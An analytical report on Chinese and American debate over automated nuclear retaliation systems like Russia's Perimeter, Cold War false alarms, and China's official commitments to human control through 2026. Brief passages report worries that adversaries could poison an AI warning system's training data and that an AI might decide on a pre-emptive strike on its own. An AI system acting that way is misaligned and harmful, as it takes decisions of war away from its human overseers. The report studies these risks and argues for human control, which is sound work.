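By Horowitz's reasoning, this would be a case for automation. Li shares the worry that makes automatic retaliation attractive, but he wants people to decide whether to retaliate. For the weaker side, he suggests better concealment and decoys, routes planned to avoid satellites, and quieter submarines, some of it with the help of AI. He also wants China and the United States to exchange information about their intentions.

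The volume's longest essay, *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, deals more with the balance of power than with launch procedures. She takes the Cold War idea of strategic stability mainly from a joint Soviet-American statement of 1990 and does not mention Perimeter. She expects better sensors and automatic target recognition to hurt China and Russia most, because both rely heavily on mobile missiles. A country with superior AI might also estimate how much damage the other side's counterattack would do, which would make the threat of that counterattack less credible.

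Cai writes that AI in command and control might serve as a "trusted adviser" to decision-makers and so reduce the risk of war, but that hackers and bad information might also lead to a mistaken launch. She adapted this assessment from presentations by a Japanese official and by Topychkanov, so it reflects the workshop's views as much as hers. In her conclusion, she calls AI systems inherently fragile and unpredictable, points out that nobody can take back a nuclear attack, and asks the major powers to avoid excessive dependence on AI. These are reasons against automatic retaliation, though she never considers it as a policy.

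Jiang Tianjiao, who taught international relations in Shanghai, thinks some unmanned weapons, including underwater drones, make accidental launch and nuclear war more likely because they can malfunction and no human controls them. He is also sceptical that AI can do much for deterrence, because deterrence works on an opponent's mind and he doubts a machine can handle the history, religion and bureaucratic rivalry that influence leaders' decisions. He writes that Chinese strategic culture treats human beings and their political intentions as the core factor in war.

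These three wrote under their own names and for publication abroad. Saalman's account of the workshop, which quotes Chinese participants without naming them, is less clear-cut. One participant called automated nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", because Russia and the United States were no longer merely considering launch on warning. This conflates launch on warning with automated response, since a president who launches on warning still decides to do it. The speaker may have meant that a few minutes' warning leaves so little to decide that the response is automatic in practice.

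A Chinese expert, possibly the same one, warned that American advances in AI might turn China's second strike into a "third strike", meaning that China could suffer several attacks in a row and have no chance left to retaliate. The expert argued that China would then have to take countermeasures in advance, although its policy of no first use had not changed. Saalman does not report what the countermeasures would be. They could include a higher alert level, early warning counterstrike (the Chinese term for launching after an attack is detected and before it lands) or an automatic trigger, though she records nobody proposing an automatic trigger. Elsewhere she writes that East Asian experts saw advantages in machines that decide by objective criteria and avoid human error. The workshop included Japanese and South Koreans, so this cannot count as a Chinese view.

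### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in August 2019 in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine about defence. The article is also on the website of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education. Lowther taught courses on nuclear command and control for the Air Force at a research institute in Louisiana, and McGiffin was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology.

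Lowther and McGiffin base their argument on the shrinking time an American president has to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact, according to a RAND Corporation engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive undetected. Before impact, the American system has to detect the attack, the president has to decide, and the order has to reach the forces. They fear that an enemy who thinks this cannot be done in time will be more tempted to attack.

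They blame both Russia and China for the shrinking time, although nearly all the weapons they name are Russian. They consider three responses that do not involve AI:

- The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack and retaliate afterwards, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. This would mean accepting many American deaths, and possibly the loss of the leadership.
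- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They call this contrary to American values but preferable to destruction.
- It could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they too had only minutes to react and would want arms control. This would fail if one power, and they name China, refused to negotiate.

The plan to ride out an attack is roughly the one China had followed for decades. Lowther and McGiffin grant that it might deter an enemy, but think it would require a radical change to an American modernisation programme already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

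Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. The machine would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out, which would be automatic retaliation in the strict sense. Perimeter, by most accounts, waits for nuclear explosions and leaves the final step to a crew, whereas the American system could act while missiles were still in flight and the president was still alive. Lowther and McGiffin present this difference as a strength, since their system would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat".

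Later in the article they are more cautious. A machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learned the board game Go, because there are no nuclear wars to practise on. They think AI may be best at helping people to detect an attack and pick the planned option that fits it, and that it might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". They add that their main concern is not which solution the United States chooses. The article contains both a bold proposal and this more modest one, and they never say how much of the bold one they would give up or explain how the machine would recognise a false alarm. They made the case again in 2024.

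### American objections

Within weeks, other Americans attacked the proposal. Field (2019) reported Michael Horowitz's objections in *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Horowitz stressed automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. Field described an experiment on pilots who had said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they remembered confirming evidence that had not existed. This objection applies to the cautious version of the plan too, because a human who always agrees with the machine is not much of a safeguard. Horowitz also noted that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated data, since no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

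*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply in the same magazine as the original article, denies that the strategic picture has changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than a ballistic missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so would give a president more time. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien also doubts that the data would be reliable. Go players can see every piece, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them. He prefers mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, or sealed instructions aboard submarines. A commentator at CSIS, a Washington think tank, seemed surprised that the debate was still going on.

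Horowitz's last point is the strongest in the American case. A president can take time to decide as long as enough weapons would survive to retaliate, and the United States is confident that its weapons would. O'Brien's point that American missile submarines are always at sea supports this. The argument is harder to apply to China, because Li, Cai and the expert who spoke of a third strike all doubted that China's second strike would stay secure against a country with better AI. The objections about bias and bad data would apply equally to both countries.

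### Chinese reactions in 2019

A search of the Chinese-language web found no Chinese response from 2019 to Lowther and McGiffin's article. The search returned only English pages, so it is poor evidence that Chinese newspapers and military journals ignored the article. It is unknown who first reported it in China, or whether that writer took it for American policy or for the opinion of two individuals.

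The SIPRI essays do not settle the matter either. None of the three Chinese authors discussed here mentions the American proposal, but they may have had no chance to. They gave their papers in September 2018, and although a footnote in Li's essay records a visit to a website on 21 August 2019, the volume was by then within weeks of publication. Li does describe the American position before the article had any influence on it, drawing on General Hyten, who wanted people to keep the decision.

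A Chinese reader could have supported either interpretation. Lowther and McGiffin both had jobs connected with the Air Force, they named China as part of the threat, and their text appeared on an Air Force website. But they were criticising the government's current plans, and the same magazine published the most detailed reply less than a month later. Over the next few years, Chinese authors wrote more openly about automatic retaliation, including in the PLA Daily in 2021.

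## Chinese arguments against automatic retaliation, 2020 to 2023

On 20 July 2021 the PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published an expert's warning against developing automated nuclear retaliation systems. Few other Chinese writers discussed such systems directly in these years. Most raised the question of machines launching nuclear weapons while writing about military AI in general or AI in nuclear command and control.

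The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, summarised the PLA Daily article in a single sentence in 2026. It reported that the expert cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983, but did not give the expert's name or the article's title. Web searches do not find the original. It is therefore unclear whether the writer was an officer or a civilian, and whether the warning concerned Perimeter, the American proposal of 2019 or an idea under discussion in China. The newspaper would be unlikely to print a view that the military leadership opposed, but an expert's opinion published there is not doctrine.

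### The alarms of 1980 and 1983

At 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a call from his military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, were reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, an American nuclear policy group, Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation when he learned that the report was false.

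Accounts of the cause of the June 1980 false alarm differ. The Arms Control Association blames software that simulated a Soviet attack and somehow entered the live warning system. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates a very similar mistake, involving a technician's training tape, to 1979. The Association has probably confused the two incidents, since the usual explanation for June 1980 is a failed chip. A chip can fail without human error, whereas in the tape incident computers passed on a person's mistake.

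American officers were used to doubtful readings. The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war* counts 3,703 routine conferences about the missile displays between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly seven a day. Some followed only a change of satellite or radar, so not all were false alarms. No alert had ever reached the highest stage, a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president.

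Li Xiang had already used the 1983 false alarm in his SIPRI essay. On 26 September of that year, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a secret bunker near Moscow when a newly installed warning system reported an American launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) stresses that the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner only three weeks earlier. Petrov later explained that he did not expect a real American attack to begin with so few missiles. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes his decision as a guess based on instinct and suggests that an officer who simply trusted the system might have caused a nuclear war.

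### What the alarms prove about automatic retaliation

Like Li's use of the 1983 alarm, the PLA Daily expert's two cases are arguments against launching on warning, not against Perimeter, so they may apply more to China than to Russia. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had the radars and infrared satellites to launch a counterstrike before enemy warheads landed. If China automated such a counterstrike, it would face the same danger that arose in 1980 and 1983.

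The Brzezinski and Petrov incidents are weaker evidence that people are reliable. They are famous because somebody caught the mistake, and two successes cannot show how often people would fail. Brzezinski was ready to recommend retaliation, but held back because other people were still checking the report and reached him in time. Petrov had less information and happened to be sceptical.

A delay and a correction prevented disaster in 1980. An automatic system could include both, as the early Soviet plan for Perimeter did, but that plan's stop order would have worked only if someone was still alive to find the error and had a working channel to send the order.

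Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* considers what would have happened in September 1983 if an AI had been making the launch decision. Engineers would have trained it on the doctrines and expectations of the time, perhaps using imaginary scenarios, and it might well have launched. This is conjecture, since the result would depend on the training. But better sensors would not remove this danger, because software trained on Cold War assumptions would have rated the alarm as plausible as a frightened officer would.

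The two alarms also have no bearing on the risk of missing a real attack, which worried the analysts in Saalman's study. Those analysts could accept everything the PLA Daily's expert wrote and still ask what happens if an attack is real and nobody is left to retaliate.

### An invented example: two safeguards that fail together

Perimeter requires both an explosion and a lost line to the leaders. This protects less well against false alarms if the same problem can make both readings wrong.

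The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors falsely register a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 100 chance that the line to the leaders fails although they are alive. If the faults are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

A single cause could produce both faults, such as a failure in the computer that collects the readings or a heavy conventional bombardment that shakes the sensors and cuts the cables. If every false explosion came with a lost line for this reason, the chance of both would rise to 1 in 1,000. That is the maximum, because the two faults cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The system would then be a hundred times more dangerous, although each part would be as reliable as before.

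Even a small overlap in causes greatly raises the chance of both faults happening together. If only one in ten false detections of an explosion had a cause that also cut the line, and the rest were independent, the chance of both would be about 1 in 9,200, nearly eleven times the figure for independent faults.

The PLA Daily expert's argument can be extended to systems that wait for explosions. If a chip did cause the June 1980 alarm, the fault was in the electronics behind the displays, and the sensors had detected nothing. A similar fault in Perimeter's equipment could affect several readings at once. A human crew would help only if it had another way to find out what had happened, because officers who see only the same faulty readings cannot check them independently.

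The United States tries to deal with this by requiring two different kinds of source, normally satellites and radars, to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch. The Jamestown Foundation suspects that China lacks such a rule. Chinese researchers, several of them connected with the PLA, have worked on merging data from many sensors into a single assessment, which can make detection faster and more accurate but also hide whether the sources agree. Even so, the Foundation thinks China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation as part of its early warning counterstrike posture.

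### Perimeter in a Shanghai newspaper

Twenty days after the PLA Daily article, the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News published a far more dramatic account of the Russian system, Chang Lijun's *俄罗斯如何对敌核反击* (How Russia would launch a nuclear counterattack, 2021). Chang wrote it after Russia's chief of the General Staff set out the conditions for nuclear use in late July.

Chang divides Russian retaliation into human and "non-human" types. In the first, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, and at least two of the three must send the order. The briefcases are part of a command system called Kazbek. According to Chang, it has been activated only once, in January 1995. Norway had notified Russia before launching a large research rocket, but the Russian foreign ministry mislaid the notice, and President Yeltsin opened his briefcase.

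The non-human kind is Perimeter, which Chang calls "fully automated". Its command centres monitor seismic activity, radiation, air pressure, temperature, military radio frequencies, the amount of traffic, and data from the missile warning network. When these suggest a nuclear attack, the system queries the General Staff. If the answer is reassuring, it goes back to monitoring. If there is no answer, it queries Kazbek, and if that also fails, AI software decides on a counterattack by itself. Chang adds that nobody can then stop it, because its designers built it for a final battle.

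This resembles Topychkanov's sequence of unanswered queries, except that in Topychkanov's version commanders can cancel each step. Chang also leaves out the leaders' advance permission and the bunker crew. He presents as fact both the unconfirmed report of AI software and the claim that Putin formally announced Perimeter's return in 2018.

Western popular writing contains the same confusion about AI. Engadget published an extract from a book by Buchanan and Imbrie in its *Hitting the Books* series and wrote in the headline that the Soviets had once "tasked an AI" with mutually assured destruction.

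Chang's American comparison is misleading in another way. He describes an airborne command post that the United States kept aloft around the clock from 1961 to 1990, with a crew of 15 ready to take over if the ground command centres were destroyed. Because people staffed this reserve post, the example supports having backup commanders, not automating retaliation.

Chang finds Perimeter frightening but blames the United States for its return. He does not say whether China should have a similar system. One newspaper feature cannot represent the whole Chinese press, but this one shows that a Chinese reader in 2021 could easily have come to think of Perimeter as a machine beyond anyone's control. Someone who rejected such a machine might still accept a semi-automatic system with a human crew, which is probably what Perimeter is.

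### Why Chinese authors distrust a machine's judgement

*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) has the widest selection of Chinese objections. Su and Yuan, both at SIPRI, translated extracts from Chinese journals and books for the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. Most of the extracts are about AI in command or warning systems and do not mention automatic retaliation, so their objections may not apply to it.

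Su and Yuan quote an author who argues that nuclear security rests on reliability and trust, and that people are unlikely to believe an AI that cannot explain its instructions. Feng Shuai had raised the issue of reliability in a 2018 article on AI and international relations.

The objection is strongest against an AI that advises commanders, because advice is useless if nobody believes it. An automatic trigger does not have to persuade anyone, but its designers need to know in advance how it will respond to an attack they did not imagine. They cannot fully know this about a program that has learned its own patterns from data, but they can read a list of fixed conditions such as Perimeter's. The argument therefore counts heavily against an automatic retaliation system that uses modern AI and hardly at all against the Soviet system.

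Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University conclude in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (The impact of AI on the form of war and its strategic significance) (2020) that helping a leader process information is different from making the strategic decision. They describe current AI as a tool that finds correlations in data and does well on tasks with clear rules and easily quantified values, such as chess or image recognition. Strategic problems between great powers do not always have clear rules, and many of the factors that shape leaders' decisions cannot be turned into data.

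Jia and Wang do not apply this to a launch order, but it fits. Detecting an explosion is a task with clear rules. The rules are much less clear for judging whether it calls for retaliation, which the Soviet procedure left leaders free to do. Even if retaliation after a massive attack is the simplest decision a government could face, as a supporter of automation could argue, the program would still have to recognise that it was facing that case.

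Several Chinese authors fear that an enemy could deceive the system. According to one of them, quoted by Su and Yuan, an adversary can hide or redesign its mobile launchers so that sensors misread them, or "contaminate" the AI's training data so that the program learns to classify things wrongly. The author adds that it is often difficult to verify the program's warnings in the real world.

A country planning to attack China would want an automatic trigger to ignore the attack and would have no reason to provoke a Chinese missile launch. Deception is usually assumed to cause an unwanted launch, but poisoned data can also cause missed attacks, which ought to make the objection persuasive to the analysts most tempted by automation. A third country or a terrorist group might want to provoke a launch, and the passage mentions third parties as well as opponents. A system with no training data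 is not vulnerable to data poisoning, but an enemy could still feed false signals to its seismic or radiation sensors.

Chinese authors disagree more about speed than about the other grounds for opposing automatic retaliation. According to one extract in Su and Yuan, intelligent warning systems make it hard to intervene and stop a false alarm. According to another, the software may react too quickly and may be unable to tell a threat from a system fault. Luo Xi made a similar argument in a 2019 article whose title says that AI may increase the risk of nuclear war. As Jia and Wang summarise it, AI that assists decisions could shorten the course of a war and so make escalation more likely.

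Other Chinese analysts think AI could improve warning data, help to separate real alarms from false ones and give people more time to decide. The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in the journal Foreign Affairs Review as an example of this view.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about automatic launch. Software that finishes its analysis four minutes sooner would give leaders four more minutes to decide, but only if it does not launch the missiles itself. Zhang and Du's argument therefore supports using AI for warning while leaving the launch decision to humans. The danger is that an armed force that values speed will want to use the saved time to launch earlier. The Jamestown Foundation notes that in 2025 the director of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy received praise for removing security measures that had slowed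 command and control.

The responsibility argument comes mostly from writing on autonomous battlefield weapons. An author quoted by Su and Yuan describes a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets as a fusion of weapon and combatant. Such a weapon has neither a moral sense nor legal personality. If it broke the laws of war, for example by failing to distinguish soldiers from civilians, it would be unclear who should be held responsible.

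The question is easier to answer in the nuclear case. Leaders who switched on an automatic system would be responsible for doing so, just as a person who sets a trap is responsible for setting it. But they could not take responsibility for judging the particular attack, because they would have approved a rule before knowing the facts. The objection is that nobody would have weighed whether this retaliation, against these targets, was justified. Like Li's earlier point about responsibility, it would still apply however much the engineering improved.

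Two further worries concern what AI would do when no nuclear attack has occurred. Huang (2020) argues in *智能武器* (Intelligent weapons) that intelligent weapons bring new risks and uncertainty to the everyday management of nuclear arms. A retaliation system that ran permanently would be exposed to these risks for decades, while one that leaders activated only in a crisis would avoid most of them. An author whom Su and Yuan quote in their chapter on foreign militaries warns that an AI might decide on a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it saw a chance of final advantage, which in China's case would break the no-first-use pledge. This warning applies to a system free to choose its own strategy, not to a trigger that could fire only after explosions on Chinese soil.

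### Whether surviving missiles make a dead hand unnecessary

Whether a country needs a machine to retaliate is a separate question from whether the machine can be trusted. Jia and Wang maintain that AI will have little effect on whether nuclear forces survive an attack, contradicting Li Xiang and Cai Cuihong, who had feared a year earlier that it would make China's mobile missiles more vulnerable.

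Jia and Wang base their case on physical limits. AI can only process signals that sensors have picked up, so it cannot help when a target gives off too little for a radar or satellite to detect. The side that hides its missiles can also deceive the software. Drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos and would struggle to find every launch vehicle hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. A limited number of underwater drones could not find and sink every missile submarine. Jia and Wang are equally sceptical about missile defence, because better target recognition would not change the cost of interceptors or the overall reliability of the system, and drones cannot catch warheads in the later stages of flight.

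They argue that because enough weapons would survive a first strike, no great power gains a reason to launch one, and none will change its nuclear strategy because of AI. They add in a footnote that a state with a reliable second strike does not need to be able to launch on warning, so its leaders do not have to decide within a few minutes.

That removes one motive for automation, the shortage of time, much as Horowitz had argued for the United States.

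Protecting missiles in tunnels does not remove the Soviet Union's motive for building Perimeter, because the missiles can survive while everyone with authority to launch them is dead. Jia and Wang's discussion of nuclear weapons does not cover the command system. Cunningham found that China put strict control by its leaders ahead of the command system's survival, so one might reasonably worry about that part of the deterrent.

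Their analysis of conventional war makes the gap more noticeable. They argue that modern forces depend on key points such as command centres, bases and radar stations, that AI will not make these much harder to destroy, and that swarms of cheap drones will make attacks on them more effective. They consider this good for peace because both sides would fear the collapse of their forces. They do not ask what would happen if the command centres under attack also handled nuclear orders. Near the end, they list the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces as a possible cause of accidental escalation, but not as a threat to China's ability to order retaliation.

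A surviving force makes it easier to retaliate without automation after a country's leaders are killed. If missiles can stay hidden for days, a successor has time to reach a working command post and give the order. The country needs repairable communications and a clear line of succession. A dead hand would add something only if no legitimate successor could be expected to survive, or if the leaders did not trust a successor to retaliate.

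Other Chinese authors think the optimism about survival is misplaced. Su and Yuan quote several who expect AI to help an attacker find mobile and hidden launchers, and one who predicts that an arms race will force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. If that author is right, a state could understand the case against automatic retaliation and still move towards it out of fear for its second strike. Horowitz had made the same prediction about vulnerable nuclear powers. Jia and Wang themselves leave room for doubt, warning that AI may develop in sudden leaps.

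### How far the agreement goes

Despite these disagreements, Su and Yuan find what "seems a general consensus" that AI should have only an auxiliary role at the strategic level of command, and that people should keep the authority to make the final decision however quickly the technology develops.

The finding rests on unofficial writings by policy experts, academics and some PLA officers. Su and Yuan call their review careful but not exhaustive, and they do not count how many authors took each position. China's 2021 position paper on military AI requires human control of weapons, but they note that it does not explicitly cover nuclear systems. They also observe that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command concentrates on other countries. An author who objects to American automation may therefore not have said what China should do.

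The agreement is probably also weaker than open publications suggest. Chinese scholars and officers write under political supervision, and proposing to take nuclear launch out of the leaders' hands would challenge the Party's control of the military. Su and Yuan think that control may reduce the risks of AI. Chinese authors therefore have a strong reason to reject automatic launch in public, whatever they think of the technical arguments.

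Writers within the consensus differ on how much AI and autonomy to allow in nuclear forces. One, whom Su and Yuan quote at length, calls for the nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control, keep every launch platform under human control and never use unmanned vehicles to carry nuclear weapons. That is much stricter than letting AI assist commanders. At the other end, a passage on making nuclear launchers more autonomous is in tension with the consensus.

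The restriction to the strategic level also matters because Chinese military writers are willing to give machines part of the decision in ordinary combat. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, finds that PLA writers expect AI and human officers to share command and decision-making in future wars, each making up for the other's weaknesses. For nuclear weapons, they reserve the "final decision" for people, but that phrase does not specify when a person must make it. Leaders could switch on an automatic system at the start of a crisis, hours or days before the first warhead landed, and claim to have made the final decision themselves.

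## What China's official statements on human control rule out, 2021 to 2026

China's clearest public commitment to human control over nuclear use is a single sentence that Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024. It rules out a machine that launches entirely on its own, but does not specify which person must decide or when. Most methods of guaranteeing retaliation that governments have considered would therefore be compatible with it. China has not supported the international texts that go further.

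### The Chinese texts

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. As quoted in Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, the position paper says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that governments must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It does not specify which systems are relevant, and a Chinese diplomat could point out that the treaty concerns conventional weapons. If the position paper did cover nuclear weapons, the suspension clause would be a serious obstacle to a dead hand system, which is meant to work even when everyone who could stop it is dead.

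In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. The initiative did not single out nuclear weapons.

Chinese and American officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November, Xi and Biden met in Lima, where both were attending a summit of Pacific economies. According to the American account, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese wording, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, means the same, so both accounts specify human control over the decision.

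Chinese scholars sometimes paraphrase the two presidents' sentence more broadly. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the principle as ensuring that nuclear weapons are "always under human control" (essay in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). That would also cover how forces store, move and alert the weapons, which the presidents did not mention.

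The narrower wording looks significant when compared with a text that China had turned down two months earlier. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reports that 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", in which they promised human control "and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, and the White House had already disclosed that China had refused to make a commitment about who makes such decisions.

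The United States, Britain and France had used a longer version of the Seoul formula in a 2022 UN working paper. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes it as covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the sensors and analysis used before a decision, and "executing" covers the orders that follow it. Xi accepted only human control over the decision itself. China may not have objected to the wording, however, since Saalman notes that it has largely withheld support from Western-led forums on military AI.

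China then reverted to the older language. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses. At the UN that autumn, China's disarmament ambassador called for three principles for military AI: prudence with "agile" governance, a people-centred approach, and multilateralism (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). In a white paper on arms control published on 27 November 2025, the government held people ultimately responsible for what military AI does and called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent unauthorised actions. The official English translation also introduced a new term, "human primacy".

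Saalman treats the white paper as a return to a vaguer position and concludes that China's posture may change. The white paper is weak evidence of a retreat. A general passage on military AI could repeat the 2021 formula without withdrawing what Xi had said in Lima, and the Chinese scholars writing in June 2026 still treated his affirmation as a foundation for further talks. But the white paper was the obvious place to make Xi's summit statement declared Chinese policy, and the government did not do so. Its wording also restricts automation less than the 2021 clause on suspension did, because a retaliatory launch that China's leaders had approved in advance would not be an unauthorised action, even if a machine carried it out.

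### Votes and signatures

Four days after the white paper, the UN General Assembly voted on its first resolution about AI in nuclear command and control, sponsored by Mexico. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, takes note of the Lima affirmation but goes well beyond it. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system. It also urges nuclear powers to publish doctrines stating that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments how they will put this into practice.

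Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records a vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. UN Press lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China abstained, so neither China nor the United States voted for the resolution, although it cited their affirmation with approval.

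China explained its vote, but its exact objection is unclear. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, which had given two different reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States complained that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The first objection is about who should negotiate and the second is a defence of using AI in these systems, but neither is an argument for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons.

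States that abstained did not necessarily oppose human control. Japan, explaining its own abstention on 3 November, asked for a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that the nuclear powers had chosen "to turn their back" although Mexico had tried to accommodate them.

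The Assembly also passed a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The published totals do not show how China voted on it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against both resolutions. China was less hostile than the United States or Russia, at least on the nuclear resolution.

China has mostly declined to endorse the texts produced by the summits on military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023. Saalman counts 58 signatories of the 2023 call to action and 63 countries behind the Seoul blueprint, slightly more than GZERO Media counts for Seoul, and says China endorsed neither. News reports in 2023 named China among the supporters of the first text, so the record for that year is uncertain. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries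 signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Beijing Daily article that attributes the American refusal to a wish to protect a technological lead.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, so it produced no agreed position on AI in nuclear command. A search found no record of what China's delegates argued there on the subject. On 27 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that mentioned this failure and called on the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament obligations. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) gives the vote as 150 to 7 with 25 abstentions, and China was among the seven. The resolution concerned disarmament in general, so China's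 vote reveals little about its attitude to machine launch.

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, but a search found no report of a new vote. At a meeting in early December, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals entirely under human control. China and the other eight nuclear-armed states did not attend, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

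### Four designs

The table compares what the Lima affirmation and two stricter texts would permit. The column for the 2021 paper applies only if its "relevant weapon systems" include nuclear ones.

| Design | Lima affirmation, 2024 | Chinese position paper, 2021 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that launches alone | Excluded, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Excluded, because nobody may be left to stop it | Excluded |
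| Perimeter-like system with a crew | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can stop it | Allowed if the crew really oversees it |
| Pre-delegation to officers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI that only advises | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed under human oversight |

A machine that launched weapons without anyone having authorized it to do so would violate the affirmation on any reading. But the best-known plans for automatic retaliation all gave leaders a role before any launch. In the plan that the Soviet command rejected, the supreme commander would have activated the system at the first signs of attack. Lowther and McGiffin wanted the president to choose the responses in advance. A government with such a system could claim that a human had controlled the decision by setting the rules.

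That reading is strained. Controlling a decision ordinarily includes being able to change it once the facts are known, and leaders who have been killed cannot do so. The affirmation therefore probably excludes these designs too, but its text would not settle the argument because it does not specify when humans must have control.

If Perimeter needs a bunker crew to launch, the leaders' advance permission and the crew's action would together meet the standard of human control that Xi and Biden affirmed, even if the officers were so well drilled that none would ever refuse. In Topychkanov's version, Perimeter needs no crew's consent and would count as an automatic system. Outsiders cannot confirm whether a crew's consent is required, so they cannot tell whether Russia's system meets the standard.

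Even the crewed version would be hard to defend under the broader American, British and French formula. Sensors supply much of the information, and the missiles can launch from their silos without any action by their own crews, so people are not involved in every critical action.

The affirmation of human control does not rule out pre-delegating launch authority, because an officer is a human being. It does not require that the human be a head of state, or that the officer have seen anything more than a checklist. China could authorize a submarine captain to launch after losing contact with Beijing without contradicting it. The Party's insistence on keeping the decision to itself is a much stronger restraint on pre-delegation.

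The affirmation also allows AI to advise on retaliation, however persuasive the advice. A leader who had four minutes to decide and followed an AI's confident recommendation to retaliate would still satisfy it. RSIS pointed out in October 2025 that the affirmation covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not limit AI elsewhere in the command system. Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, thinks AI's role there is the harder problem. He calls the automation of launch authority "well understood and relatively easy to proscribe", but worries that leaders may rely on an assessment without knowing that AI shaped it. Qi Haotian, a security specialist at Peking University, similarly writes in the Tsinghua collection that AI is not simply a matter of "controlling the button", because it enters strategic decisions at many points.

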